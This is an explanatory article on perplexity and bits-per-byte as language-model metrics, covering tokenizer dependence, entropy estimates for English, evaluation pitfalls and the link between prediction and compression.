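# Perplexity and Bits-per-Byte as Measures of How Well Language Models Generalise

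## What do perplexity and bits-per-byte measure?

Perplexity and bits-per-byte are scores for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester shows the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave each piece before seeing it. Higher probabilities produce a lower, and therefore better, score. The test needs only text, not exam questions or human judges, and researchers have used it for decades to compare models. Recently, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric to inform shared safety standards.

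Many researchers take a low score as a sign that a model generalises, meaning that it does well on material not seen in training. How strongly a low score supports that conclusion depends on exactly what the score measures.

### From text to a number

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and the program that cuts text into tokens is called a tokenizer. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way to build the list of tokens. The method starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats this until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces.

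The probabilities over the whole list add up to 1. In practice none of them is exactly 0, which matters because the score would be infinite if a token given probability 0 then appeared in the text.

To score a model, the tester takes held-out text, meaning text that the developers kept out of training, and feeds it in token by token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Feed in the first three words and note how much probability the model gives to "chocolate" as the fourth. Do the same at every position, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and average. At each step the model receives the real text so far, whatever it had predicted, so the test never touches the model's own writing. The average is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

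loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, tᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Because of the logarithm, a token assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added rises steeply as the probability approaches zero. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities at each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability, divided by n.

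Both of the other scores follow from the loss. With B for the length of the text in bytes:

perplexity = exp(loss)

bits-per-byte = (n × loss) / (B × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts nats (natural-logarithm units) into bits. Computers store text in bytes. In plain English text, each letter, space or comma takes one byte, so bits-per-byte equals bits-per-character. An accented letter usually takes two bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three.

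Take the text "The cat sat down", which is 16 bytes long, and suppose a model cuts it into four tokens and gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Whole text | 1/256 | 8 | 5.55 |

Eight bits over four tokens is 2 bits per token, or a loss of 1.39 nats per token. The perplexity is 2² = 4. Using nats gives the same result, exp(1.39) ≈ 4, because the base of the logarithm cancels out. Eight bits over 16 bytes is 0.5 bits-per-byte. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the four probabilities, which one token with a very low probability can greatly lower. The ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.28, and its inverse would be about 3.6.

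A perplexity of k is usually interpreted to mean as much surprise, on average, as guessing among k equally likely choices at each step (*Perplexity*, a page hosted by the University of Ottawa). The lowest possible value is therefore 1, for a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, that would be 100,278, by the count in Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), *Large language models and the entropy of English*.

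Loss and perplexity are averages per token, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Bits-per-byte divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Converting between them requires the average token length, which *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts at around 5 characters, varying with the model and the text. At that length, a loss of 2.5 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 12, is roughly 0.72 bits per character.

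The name perplexity comes from speech recognition. In 1977 Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM proposed it as a measure of how hard a recognition task is, because vocabulary size is a poor guide. When the task is to recognise strings of random digits, ten words are equally likely at every step, so the perplexity is 10. A system that takes flight bookings might have a vocabulary of a thousand words, but if grammar and subject matter leave only five or six possible words at most points, its task is easier by this measure. Researchers later used perplexity to rank models instead of tasks, by keeping the text fixed and varying the model.

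### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Part of a model's loss comes from flaws in its predictions and part from the unpredictability of the text. Suppose that people who have written "After lunch she drank a cup of" continue with "tea" three times in four and with "coffee" otherwise. A model that gave exactly those probabilities would lose 0.42 bits on each "tea" and 2 bits on each "coffee", for an average of 0.81 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gave each word 50% would average 1 bit. One that gave "tea" 99% would average 1.67 bits, although its top guess would be right just as often as the first model's. The loss thus penalises bad calibration, a mismatch between how confident predictions are and how often they are right, which a count of wrong guesses would miss. Serrano and colleagues add that the field also had a historical reason not to simply count errors, since early models guessed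 the next word wrong so often that their error rates barely differed.

The general statement needs one line of algebra. Write P(x) for the true probability that token x comes next in a given context and Q(x) for the model's. Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits the expected loss in two:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

The sum containing only P is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor. The sum containing the ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when Q matches P. In the example, the even-odds model's cross-entropy of 1 bit consists of 0.81 bits of entropy and 0.19 bits of divergence. Averaging over all contexts gives the same split for a whole body of text.

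The minimum expected loss is the entropy, which is above zero wherever writers have a real choice of what to put next. Two models tested on the same text with the same tokens share this minimum, so the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their divergences, and they can be ranked without knowing the entropy. But a model with 10% less loss than its predecessor might have removed a tenth of the avoidable error or nearly all of it, depending on the entropy. Defining the entropy also requires a true distribution of English text, which is an idealisation because people do not write by sampling tokens from a fixed distribution. Any estimate of the entropy applies to a particular kind of text and a particular length of context.

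### Estimates of the floor for English

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used human readers to estimate the lowest average number of bits per character that any predictor of English could achieve. His alphabet had 27 symbols, the letters and the space. With no knowledge of English, a predictor needs log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits per symbol. Knowing the letter frequencies reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing the preceding letter to 3.32, and knowing the two preceding letters to about 3.1. Tables of longer combinations did not exist, so Shannon relied on the implicit knowledge of these statistics that anyone who speaks a language already has.

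He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, trying each letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each one took. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for eight. For the main experiment, he took a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the subject knew. When the subject knew 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100.

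Guess counts are not probabilities, so Shannon could only trap the entropy between two bounds. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A simplified case shows where the gap comes from. The subject's first guess is right 80% of the time, and the second guess is right the other 20%. If the subject faces the same 80–20 uncertainty at every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are coin-flips between two letters, the first guess is still right 80% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter.

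Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for 100 letters of context, and he summed up the entropy as "of the order of one bit per letter". This estimate is imprecise. His upper bound fluctuated between 1.7 and 2.3 bits for contexts of seven to fourteen letters, although the true entropy cannot rise as context grows. He attributed the fluctuation to sampling error. He had also proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser and relied on rough calculations to extend it to people. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* cites a statistical model from 1996 that reached 1.22 bits per character, already within Shannon's range, and attributes the remaining uncertainty to the human benchmark.

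In the same guessing game, a modern language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so one can directly compute how many bits each token takes. Scheibner and colleagues did this with four open models on web pages, Wikipedia articles and poems. On web text with 100 characters of context, the number of bits per character was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tried, whereas Shannon had read his own data as approaching a plateau at around 100 letters. Hilberg conjectured instead that the entropy per character keeps shrinking towards zero as context grows. The new curves are consistent with this, though they decline much more slowly than short contexts would suggest. Poems took more bits per character and did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether such differences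 between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

Because the divergence is never negative, a model's average loss on fresh text is an upper bound on the entropy, and the best model to date gives only the lowest bound so far. Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, but this doesn't establish that they had converged on the true value, because models with similar designs and training data could share the same shortfall. Scheibner and colleagues also compared each model's actual loss with the loss implied by its own probabilities. At long contexts the two matched for three models, while Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was overconfident. A match is only weak evidence that a model's loss is near the entropy, since a model based solely on the letter frequencies of English would pass the same check at 4.03 bits per letter.

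### Which kind of generalisation a held-out split tests

Unseen text can resemble the training text closely or hardly at all. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing and classified their experiments in a taxonomy called GenBench, partly by how the training and test data are related. A dataset pairs inputs x with correct outputs y, and can be described by how often each input occurs, p(x), and which outputs go with it, p(y|x). If both are the same in training and testing, the test measures in-distribution generalisation. If either differs, the test is out-of-distribution. A change in p(x) alone is covariate shift, and a change in p(y|x) alone is label shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. Hupkes and colleagues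 call a change in both full shift.

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. Moving from newspapers to chat logs changes both which contexts occur and how people continue them, so a new kind of text can easily bring a full shift.

An ordinary held-out split involves no distribution shift. The developer sets aside a random sample of the collected documents and trains on the rest, so both parts come from the same distribution. Low loss on the sample is therefore evidence of in-distribution generalisation. It does not show how well the model will do on legal contracts if the collection contained few of them. Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which systems with excellent scores on random splits failed when the test data differed in genre, topic or structure.

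Loss can still be used for some out-of-distribution tests if the tester chooses suitable text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of English and code, some as narrow as a single Reddit forum, so that nobody has to assume that a score on one distribution carries over to the others. The same approach works for other languages, or for text written after training ended. Loss is less suited to testing other types of generalisation in the GenBench taxonomy, such as compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts into new wholes with the right meaning. Testing this ability usually requires tasks with a separate input and output, and Hupkes and colleagues knew of few systematic attempts to test it in plain language models.

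It is often unclear which kind of test a large model has been given. Hupkes and colleagues trace progress on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text, from perplexities per word well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020, or from more than 6.6 bits per word to about 4.4. The early systems were trained on one part of the collection and tested on another. The 2020 figure is for OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on web pages and books, so it does not measure quite the same thing as the early figures. When a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can only assume how far the test text differs from it.

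### Base models and post-trained models

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which reduces the loss defined above on that text. Everything after that is post-training, which includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

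Published loss figures normally describe the base model. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Two products built on the same base model can therefore have the same pretraining loss but differ widely in what they can do for a user. A tester could also compute the perplexity of a post-trained model, since it still gives every token a probability. But post-training has shifted those probabilities towards answers that earn rewards and away from matching ordinary text, so a higher loss on a sample of web pages need not mean that the model has become less able.

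## When can the scores of two models be compared?

If two base models use different tokenizers, their per-token losses on the same held-out text are averages over different units, so the model with the lower loss is not necessarily the better predictor.

### Why perplexity depends on the tokenizer

Take a text of 1,000 bytes. Model A's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and model B's cuts it into 200 longer ones.

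| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| Total loss (nats) | 600 | 560 |
| Bits-per-byte | 0.866 | 0.808 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B assigned the whole text a probability e⁴⁰ times as high. B's tokens each cover five bytes instead of A's four, so each is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Bits-per-byte divides each model's total loss by the same number of bytes, so B has the better score.

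Real tokenizers can differ by more than this. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) shows a snippet of web-page code that takes 430 tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 257 with GPT-NeoX's own. Suppose two models using these tokenizers gave the snippet the same total probability. If the model with GPT-2's tokenizer had a perplexity of 3, the other would have a perplexity of 6.3. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) reports the average token length for 80 models. The average ranged from 3.6 to 4.5 bytes on English encyclopedia articles and from 1.9 to 4.2 bytes on articles in other languages.

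*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) converts a loss per token into bits-per-byte by multiplying it by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. The Pile is a collection of mostly English text from 22 sources, and GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on it. A loss of 2.5 nats per token on this text is therefore 1.06 bits-per-byte. The ratio must be measured on the same text as the loss. In *Uncheatable Eval*, the median token covers 4.8 bytes in computer science papers but 3.4 in C++ code, so applying the ratio for papers to a loss measured on code would understate bits-per-byte by about 30%.

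Words would also work as the unit. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) converts bits-per-byte into perplexity per word on the principle that a text's total information is the same however the text is divided. If the 1,000-byte text has 180 words, model A has a perplexity per word of 28.0 and model B has 22.4, so the models rank in the same order as they do by bits-per-byte. Gao and colleagues preferred bytes to characters because it is not always clear what counts as one character in Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts.

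### One text, many tokenisations

Bits-per-byte corrects the unit of measurement, but the total loss that goes into it still depends on the tokenizer. One reason is that a string usually has several tokenisations. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" could then be cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The tokenizer always produces the same one, but the model gives some probability to all four. Its probability for the string is the sum over every tokenisation T that spells it:

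p(text) = Σ p(T)

Summing the probabilities of all the possible tokenisations of a text is called marginalising over tokenisations. Testers normally score only the tokenisation that the tokeniser produces, which makes the measured loss slightly too high. The error is larger for a model that puts more probability on the other tokenisations.

The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained a model on English news and sampled 128 tokenisations of each test document. Using the estimated sum lowered perplexity per word from 22.62 to 22.56 on unseen news and from 179 to 176 on abstracts of scientific papers. Perplexity fell by up to 1.9%, but loss fell by only about 0.4%, because loss is the logarithm of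 perplexity. Chirkova and colleagues measured bits-per-character for GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, and usually found a gap below 0.5%. The gap was 1.3% for BLOOM on Basque, and for GPT-2 it reached 1.6% on tweets and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" seem to cause much of it. In the example above, A's bits-per-byte is 7% higher than B's, so corrections of this size would not change the ranking. They could change it for two models within a percent of each other, especially on unusual text.

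Researchers have since tried to remove the problem by converting token models into models that predict characters or bytes. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of the token strings that match the characters so far, dropping the least likely to save time. They report significantly better bits-per-byte for four open models. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a conversion that needs less computation and is exact for the first byte of each token but approximate for the rest. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) instead sets the probability of every tokenisation except the tokenizer's own to zero, so that the usual score accounts for all of the text's probability.

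Vieira and colleagues also show that the place where a tester cuts a text can greatly change the probability of the next word. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98. Moving the space to the end of the prompt lowers the probability of "one" to 0.0000005. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so words separated from their space were rare in the model's training data. A tester who scores only the last part of a text can therefore get an extremely high loss on the first word of that part if the cut comes just after a space.

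### The tokenizer's head start

Many papers describe bits-per-byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this with models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With V tokens in the vocabulary, each token costs log₂ V bits. A larger vocabulary makes every token more expensive but also makes tokens longer, so fewer are needed. On English web pages the two effects do not cancel:

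| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

A vocabulary of 24,114 tokens gave the lowest score of the sizes tested. The best size was 8,271 for computer code and 117,360 for Russian. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary also affects the score. Scores for two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits-per-byte on the same English text, again with untrained models.

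The differences arise because a developer builds the vocabulary from real text. Common strings become single tokens, so even a uniform guess over tokens favours ordinary English over gibberish. Bits-per-byte therefore includes the tokenizer's contribution, which is appropriate for measuring how well a complete system predicts text but distorts a measurement of how much the network learned in training. Subtracting the untrained score does not reliably correct for this, because training may make up for a poor starting point.

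Another proposal, the unigram-normalised loss, is the model's loss minus that of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Its supporters cited a correlation of 0.989 with bits-per-character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that this came almost entirely from differences in model size, since larger models do better on both scores. With the average for each size removed, the correlation was 0.057. Bits-per-character was also always best at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the normalised loss was best somewhere between 10,240 and 48,128.

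They also proved that no score can meet three reasonable demands at once:

- For a given tokenizer, only the true distribution of the text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie.

The three demands conflict. Suppose U and W are untrained models with different tokenizers and different predictions, and the test text is drawn from U's distribution. A third model uses U's tokenizer but copies W's predictions. This copy must score worse than U, because U's distribution is the true one. It must also score the same as W, because their predictions are identical. W therefore scores worse than U, which breaks the demand that untrained models tie. Bits-per-byte meets the first two demands but gives untrained models different scores. The unigram-normalised loss can give different scores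 to models with identical predictions.

Models are therefore best compared using the same tokenizer wherever possible. Magnusson and colleagues had already recommended this in Paloma, and suggested bits-per-byte as a partial fix for models whose tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found that differences in bits-per-byte between tokenizers are a poor guide to success on tasks, though that is a separate question from whether the scores are comparable.

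### How much context each token gets

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so testers have to divide longer documents to score them. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a 2,048-token window. The simplest method cuts the document into three separate chunks, so the model starts afresh twice and has almost no context for the first few tokens each time. A 512-token window would produce nine chunks and eight restarts. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) calls this lack of context the early token curse. It raises the loss most for models with short windows, even if they predict just as well as other models from the same amount of context.

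Overlapping windows reduce the problem. The tester moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and scores only the new tokens. If the window is L tokens long and the stride is S, what *Shortformer* (2020) calls the effective context is at least L − S + 1 tokens after the first window. A stride of 1 gives every token the most context and, according to *Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (2020), the lowest perplexity, but it requires a separate run of the model for each token. As a compromise, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) uses a stride of a quarter of the window, so each token after the first window has at least about three-quarters of a window of context.

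Two groups could therefore publish different perplexities for the same model on the same text without either making a mistake. Even with equal windows, the amount of context can differ, because windows are measured in tokens. A window of 2,048 tokens covers about 8,200 bytes of text at four bytes per token and about 10,200 at five. This difference can matter, because Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text keeps falling as context grows to around 10,000 characters.

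Testers must also decide whether to score documents separately or join them into a long stream, which lets the model use earlier documents as context. Gao and colleagues score each document separately, as do Magnusson and colleagues. With separate scoring, a document's length can affect its perplexity. In Paloma, short posts from the social network Gab had higher perplexities than long threads from the forum 4chan. Magnusson and colleagues attribute this largely to the amount of context, and warn against reading it as a difference in how well the models fit particular kinds of toxic language.

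### Comparing languages

Bits-per-byte is a fair way to compare two models on the same text, but not one model's scores on texts in two languages. *MYTE* (2024) explains that a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, while an English letter takes one. If a model needs 80 bits to encode 100 English letters and 80 bits to encode 100 Russian letters, it scores 0.8 bits-per-byte in English and 0.4 in Russian, even though it predicts both equally well. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models show a gap in the same direction. With the best vocabulary for each language, they scored 3.24 on English and 1.83 on Russian.

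Counting characters instead would distort the comparison in a different way. Chinese uses more bytes per character than English but needs fewer characters to express the same content. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) therefore uses parallel text, the same content in several languages, to work out how many bytes each language needs, and gives figures for 1,155 languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scores models in bits per sentence on parallel text as well as in bits-per-byte. Bits per sentence compares scores on the same content, but translations are scarcer than ordinary text and may not be typical of how people write in the language.

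### Rankings change with the test text

Even when two models share a tokenizer, a language and a context length, their ranking can depend on the test text. Paloma was designed to show this. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with one billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens, using the same tokenizer and training settings and varying only the training data. They removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, except for code. Three models were trained only on differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other three were also trained on sources such as books, academic papers and code.

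The web-only models did very badly on a few domains. One of them, trained on a filtered collection called C4, had a perplexity of 391,171 on a set of papers from the preprint server arXiv. Guessing uniformly among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would have done better. Yet the same model had a perplexity of 14 on another set of academic papers that covers much the same ground. The arXiv set contains a great deal of LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas, and C4's filters had perhaps removed nearly everything that looked like it. The model's score therefore depended far more on the papers' format than on their subject.

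Different sources can also put the models in nearly opposite orders. Magnusson and colleagues compared the ranking of the six models on each source with their ranking on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. The correlation was 0.94 for RedPajama and −0.77 for C4. The rankings on RedPajama and C4 must therefore be negatively correlated with each other, at about −0.5 or below. Six models is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a claim of lower perplexity is meaningful only if it names the text used.

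Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains, and another web-only model got worse on 43. The remaining four models got worse in only six cases between them. Increasing model size improved results more consistently than further training. In Pythia, a family of open models, larger versions did better on every domain, though the fastest-improving domain typically improved about twice as fast as the slowest.

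A model's overall score depends on the mix of domains in the test data. Paloma takes roughly 100,000 tokens from most of its domains, and most of the domains do not come from Common Crawl, so models trained only on web text score worse on it than they would on a typical sample of the web.

A model may have a higher loss on legal opinions than on news only because legal opinions are less predictable, so the difference doesn't show that the model is worse at law. Gao and colleagues accounted for this when they tested which parts of the Pile GPT-3 predicted poorly. They trained a smaller model on the whole Pile and measured how much higher its loss was on each part than on a reference set of web pages. If GPT-3's loss rose by more than the smaller model's between the web pages and a part of the Pile, that part was probably unlike GPT-3's training data.

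### Conditions for a fair comparison

How much a tester must hold fixed depends on what the comparison is meant to show. If it is meant to show that one training dataset or architecture is better than another, the models should share a tokenizer and, where possible, the order of the training data. Magnusson and colleagues also ask researchers to report the number of parameters and training tokens, so that readers can tell whether a better score might come from a larger model or more training rather than a better method. Partly trained models need to be at the same stage of their training schedule, because loss often drops near the end, when developers reduce the size of each update.

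For finished base models from different developers, a fair comparison requires:

- the same text, byte for byte, and no copies of it in either model's training data
- total loss divided by bytes, with the tokenizers named
- the same rules for splitting and joining documents, and similar amounts of context measured in bytes
- separate results for each language and domain, with enough text in each that a different sample would not change the order

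One model's lead over the other must also be larger than the remaining errors, including the one or two percent that can come from scoring only one tokenisation of the text. Outsiders can rarely check all this for private models, and it is also unclear which tokenizer was used for the loss curve that OpenAI has published.

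## Why is low loss on unseen text taken as a sign of generalisation?

A fair comparison can show that one model predicts a text better than another, but treating this as evidence of generalisation requires a further argument. The usual argument starts with the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. Compression exploits regularities, and regularities with a short description are unlikely to be accidents of the training sample. New text also combines known facts in new ways, so a model could not predict it well from memory alone. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result, but the rest of the argument relies on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

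### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Lossless compression shortens a file so that a decoder can recover it exactly. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, does this using the probabilities from any language model. It assigns each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability. The compressed file is a binary number in that interval.

In the earlier example, "The cat sat down", the four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. If "The" receives the lower half, the encoder then divides that half among the possible second tokens in the same way. The token "cat" gets a quarter of it, say from 1/8 to 1/4. Next, "sat" gets an eighth of that interval, say from 40/256 to 44/256, and "down" gets the last quarter of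 that, from 43/256 to 44/256. In binary, 43/256 is 0.00101011, and every number in the final interval begins with those eight digits after the point, so the compressed file is 00101011.

The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The number lies in the slice for "The", so the decoder feeds "The" to the model, divides again, finds "cat", and continues to the end.

The width w of the final interval equals the model's probability for the whole text. Identifying that interval takes about −log₂ w bits, which is the model's total loss in bits. The interval's edges rarely line up with binary fractions as neatly as they do here, but according to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), rounding the loss up to a whole number of bits and adding one is enough. The file is therefore less than two bits longer than the total loss, however long the text.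 Compressors can also be converted into language models. Each extra bit needed to encode a continuation halves its implied probability, so even a file compressor such as gzip can serve as a crude language model. Pachocki accordingly describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Bits-per-byte is therefore the number of bits in a compressed file for each byte of the original, which takes 8 bits per byte uncompressed. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed a megabyte of news articles from 2026 with Qwen3 models released about a year earlier. The standard compressors gzip and zstd reached 3.03 and 2.47 bits-per-byte, while the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters reached 0.80 and 0.60. The articles could not have been in the training data, so the models must have learned regularities that also hold in later news.

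### A text model compresses images and speech

Delétang and colleagues ran a harder test, using Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The model received the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, while the conventional compressors worked on whole files. The results below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original.

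| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. Either way, a text model beat compressors designed for those kinds of data. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the patterns of an image or recording from the bytes it has already received, without changing its weights. They consider it possible but unlikely that the training data included some images or audio encoded as text.

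Compressing images and speech well after training on text is a striking form of out-of-distribution generalisation, but low loss on text did not guarantee it. The small model, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia much better than gzip but more than doubled the size of images and speech. A version of Chinchilla with one billion parameters compressed Wikipedia to 11.3% of its original size but images only to 62.2%, which is worse than PNG. Compressing images may also require only a fairly simple skill, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness.

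### Counting the size of the model

Decompressing these files requires the model, but the figures so far don't include the model's size. By that measure, a program containing the whole test text could "compress" the text to almost nothing. A two-part code prevents this by adding the size of the decompression program, including the model's weights, to the size of the compressed data.

Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so counting them raises its compressed size for one gigabyte of Wikipedia from 8.3% of the original to 14,008%. The small model's result rises only from 17.0% to 17.7%, the best in the experiment, although it was trained on a tenth of the test file. The size of the weights is fixed, so it matters less as the amount of text grows. Greene calculated how much news the smallest Qwen3 model would have to compress to break even with zstd. Its weights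 take up 600 megabytes, or 4.8 billion bits, at one byte per parameter, and it saves 1.67 bits per byte compared with zstd, so it would break even at about 2.88 gigabytes.

If the test text is certain to be new, the weights cannot contain it, so the loss alone can measure how well the model predicts. The model's size matters when someone infers from low loss on the *training* text that the model will do well on other text, because a large enough model could also achieve low loss by storing the training text.

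### Why a short description limits overfitting

A model overfits when it captures accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. The minimum description length principle guards against this by choosing the model with the smallest total for the two-part code:

total length = L(model) + L(data given the model)

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the length of the model's description acts as a penalty. A more complicated model shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to describe the model. Storing the data in the model saves nothing, because it moves the bits from the description of the data to the description of the model.

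A counting argument explains why short models that fit their data tend to predict new data too. Suppose someone wants a rule for predicting 1,000 yes-or-no answers and considers only rules that fit into 100 bits, of which there are at most 2¹⁰⁰. A worthless rule, right half the time, gets all 1,000 answers right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The chance that any worthless rule on the list does so is therefore at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, so a rule that fits almost certainly reflects a real pattern. This reasoning fails if each rule can use 2,000 bits, because the list could then contain a rule to reproduce any set of answers. The argument also requires fixing the list before looking at the data.

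Large networks look hopeless by this standard if one measures them by the size of their weights. Prequential coding offers a shorter description. Philip Dawid and Jorma Rissanen developed the idea in the 1980s, and for a neural network it works like this:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained model, and the receiver decodes it.
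3. Both train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their models remain identical.
4. The sender encodes the next batch with the updated model, and they repeat the process until the data runs out.

The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The message's length is the sum of the losses on all the batches, each measured before training on that batch. This sum is the area under the curve of loss against training data.

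Suppose a model in training needs 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits to encode five successive batches, or 26 bits in total. If the final model would need 3 bits for each batch, or 15 in total, the remaining 11 bits are an estimate of how much the model learned from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this difference, the area between the loss curve and the final loss, as a rough measure of a model's information content. It also notes that the loss on each batch, measured before the model trains on it, estimates test loss. So when a model trains on each document only once, its training curve tracks how well it predicts new text.

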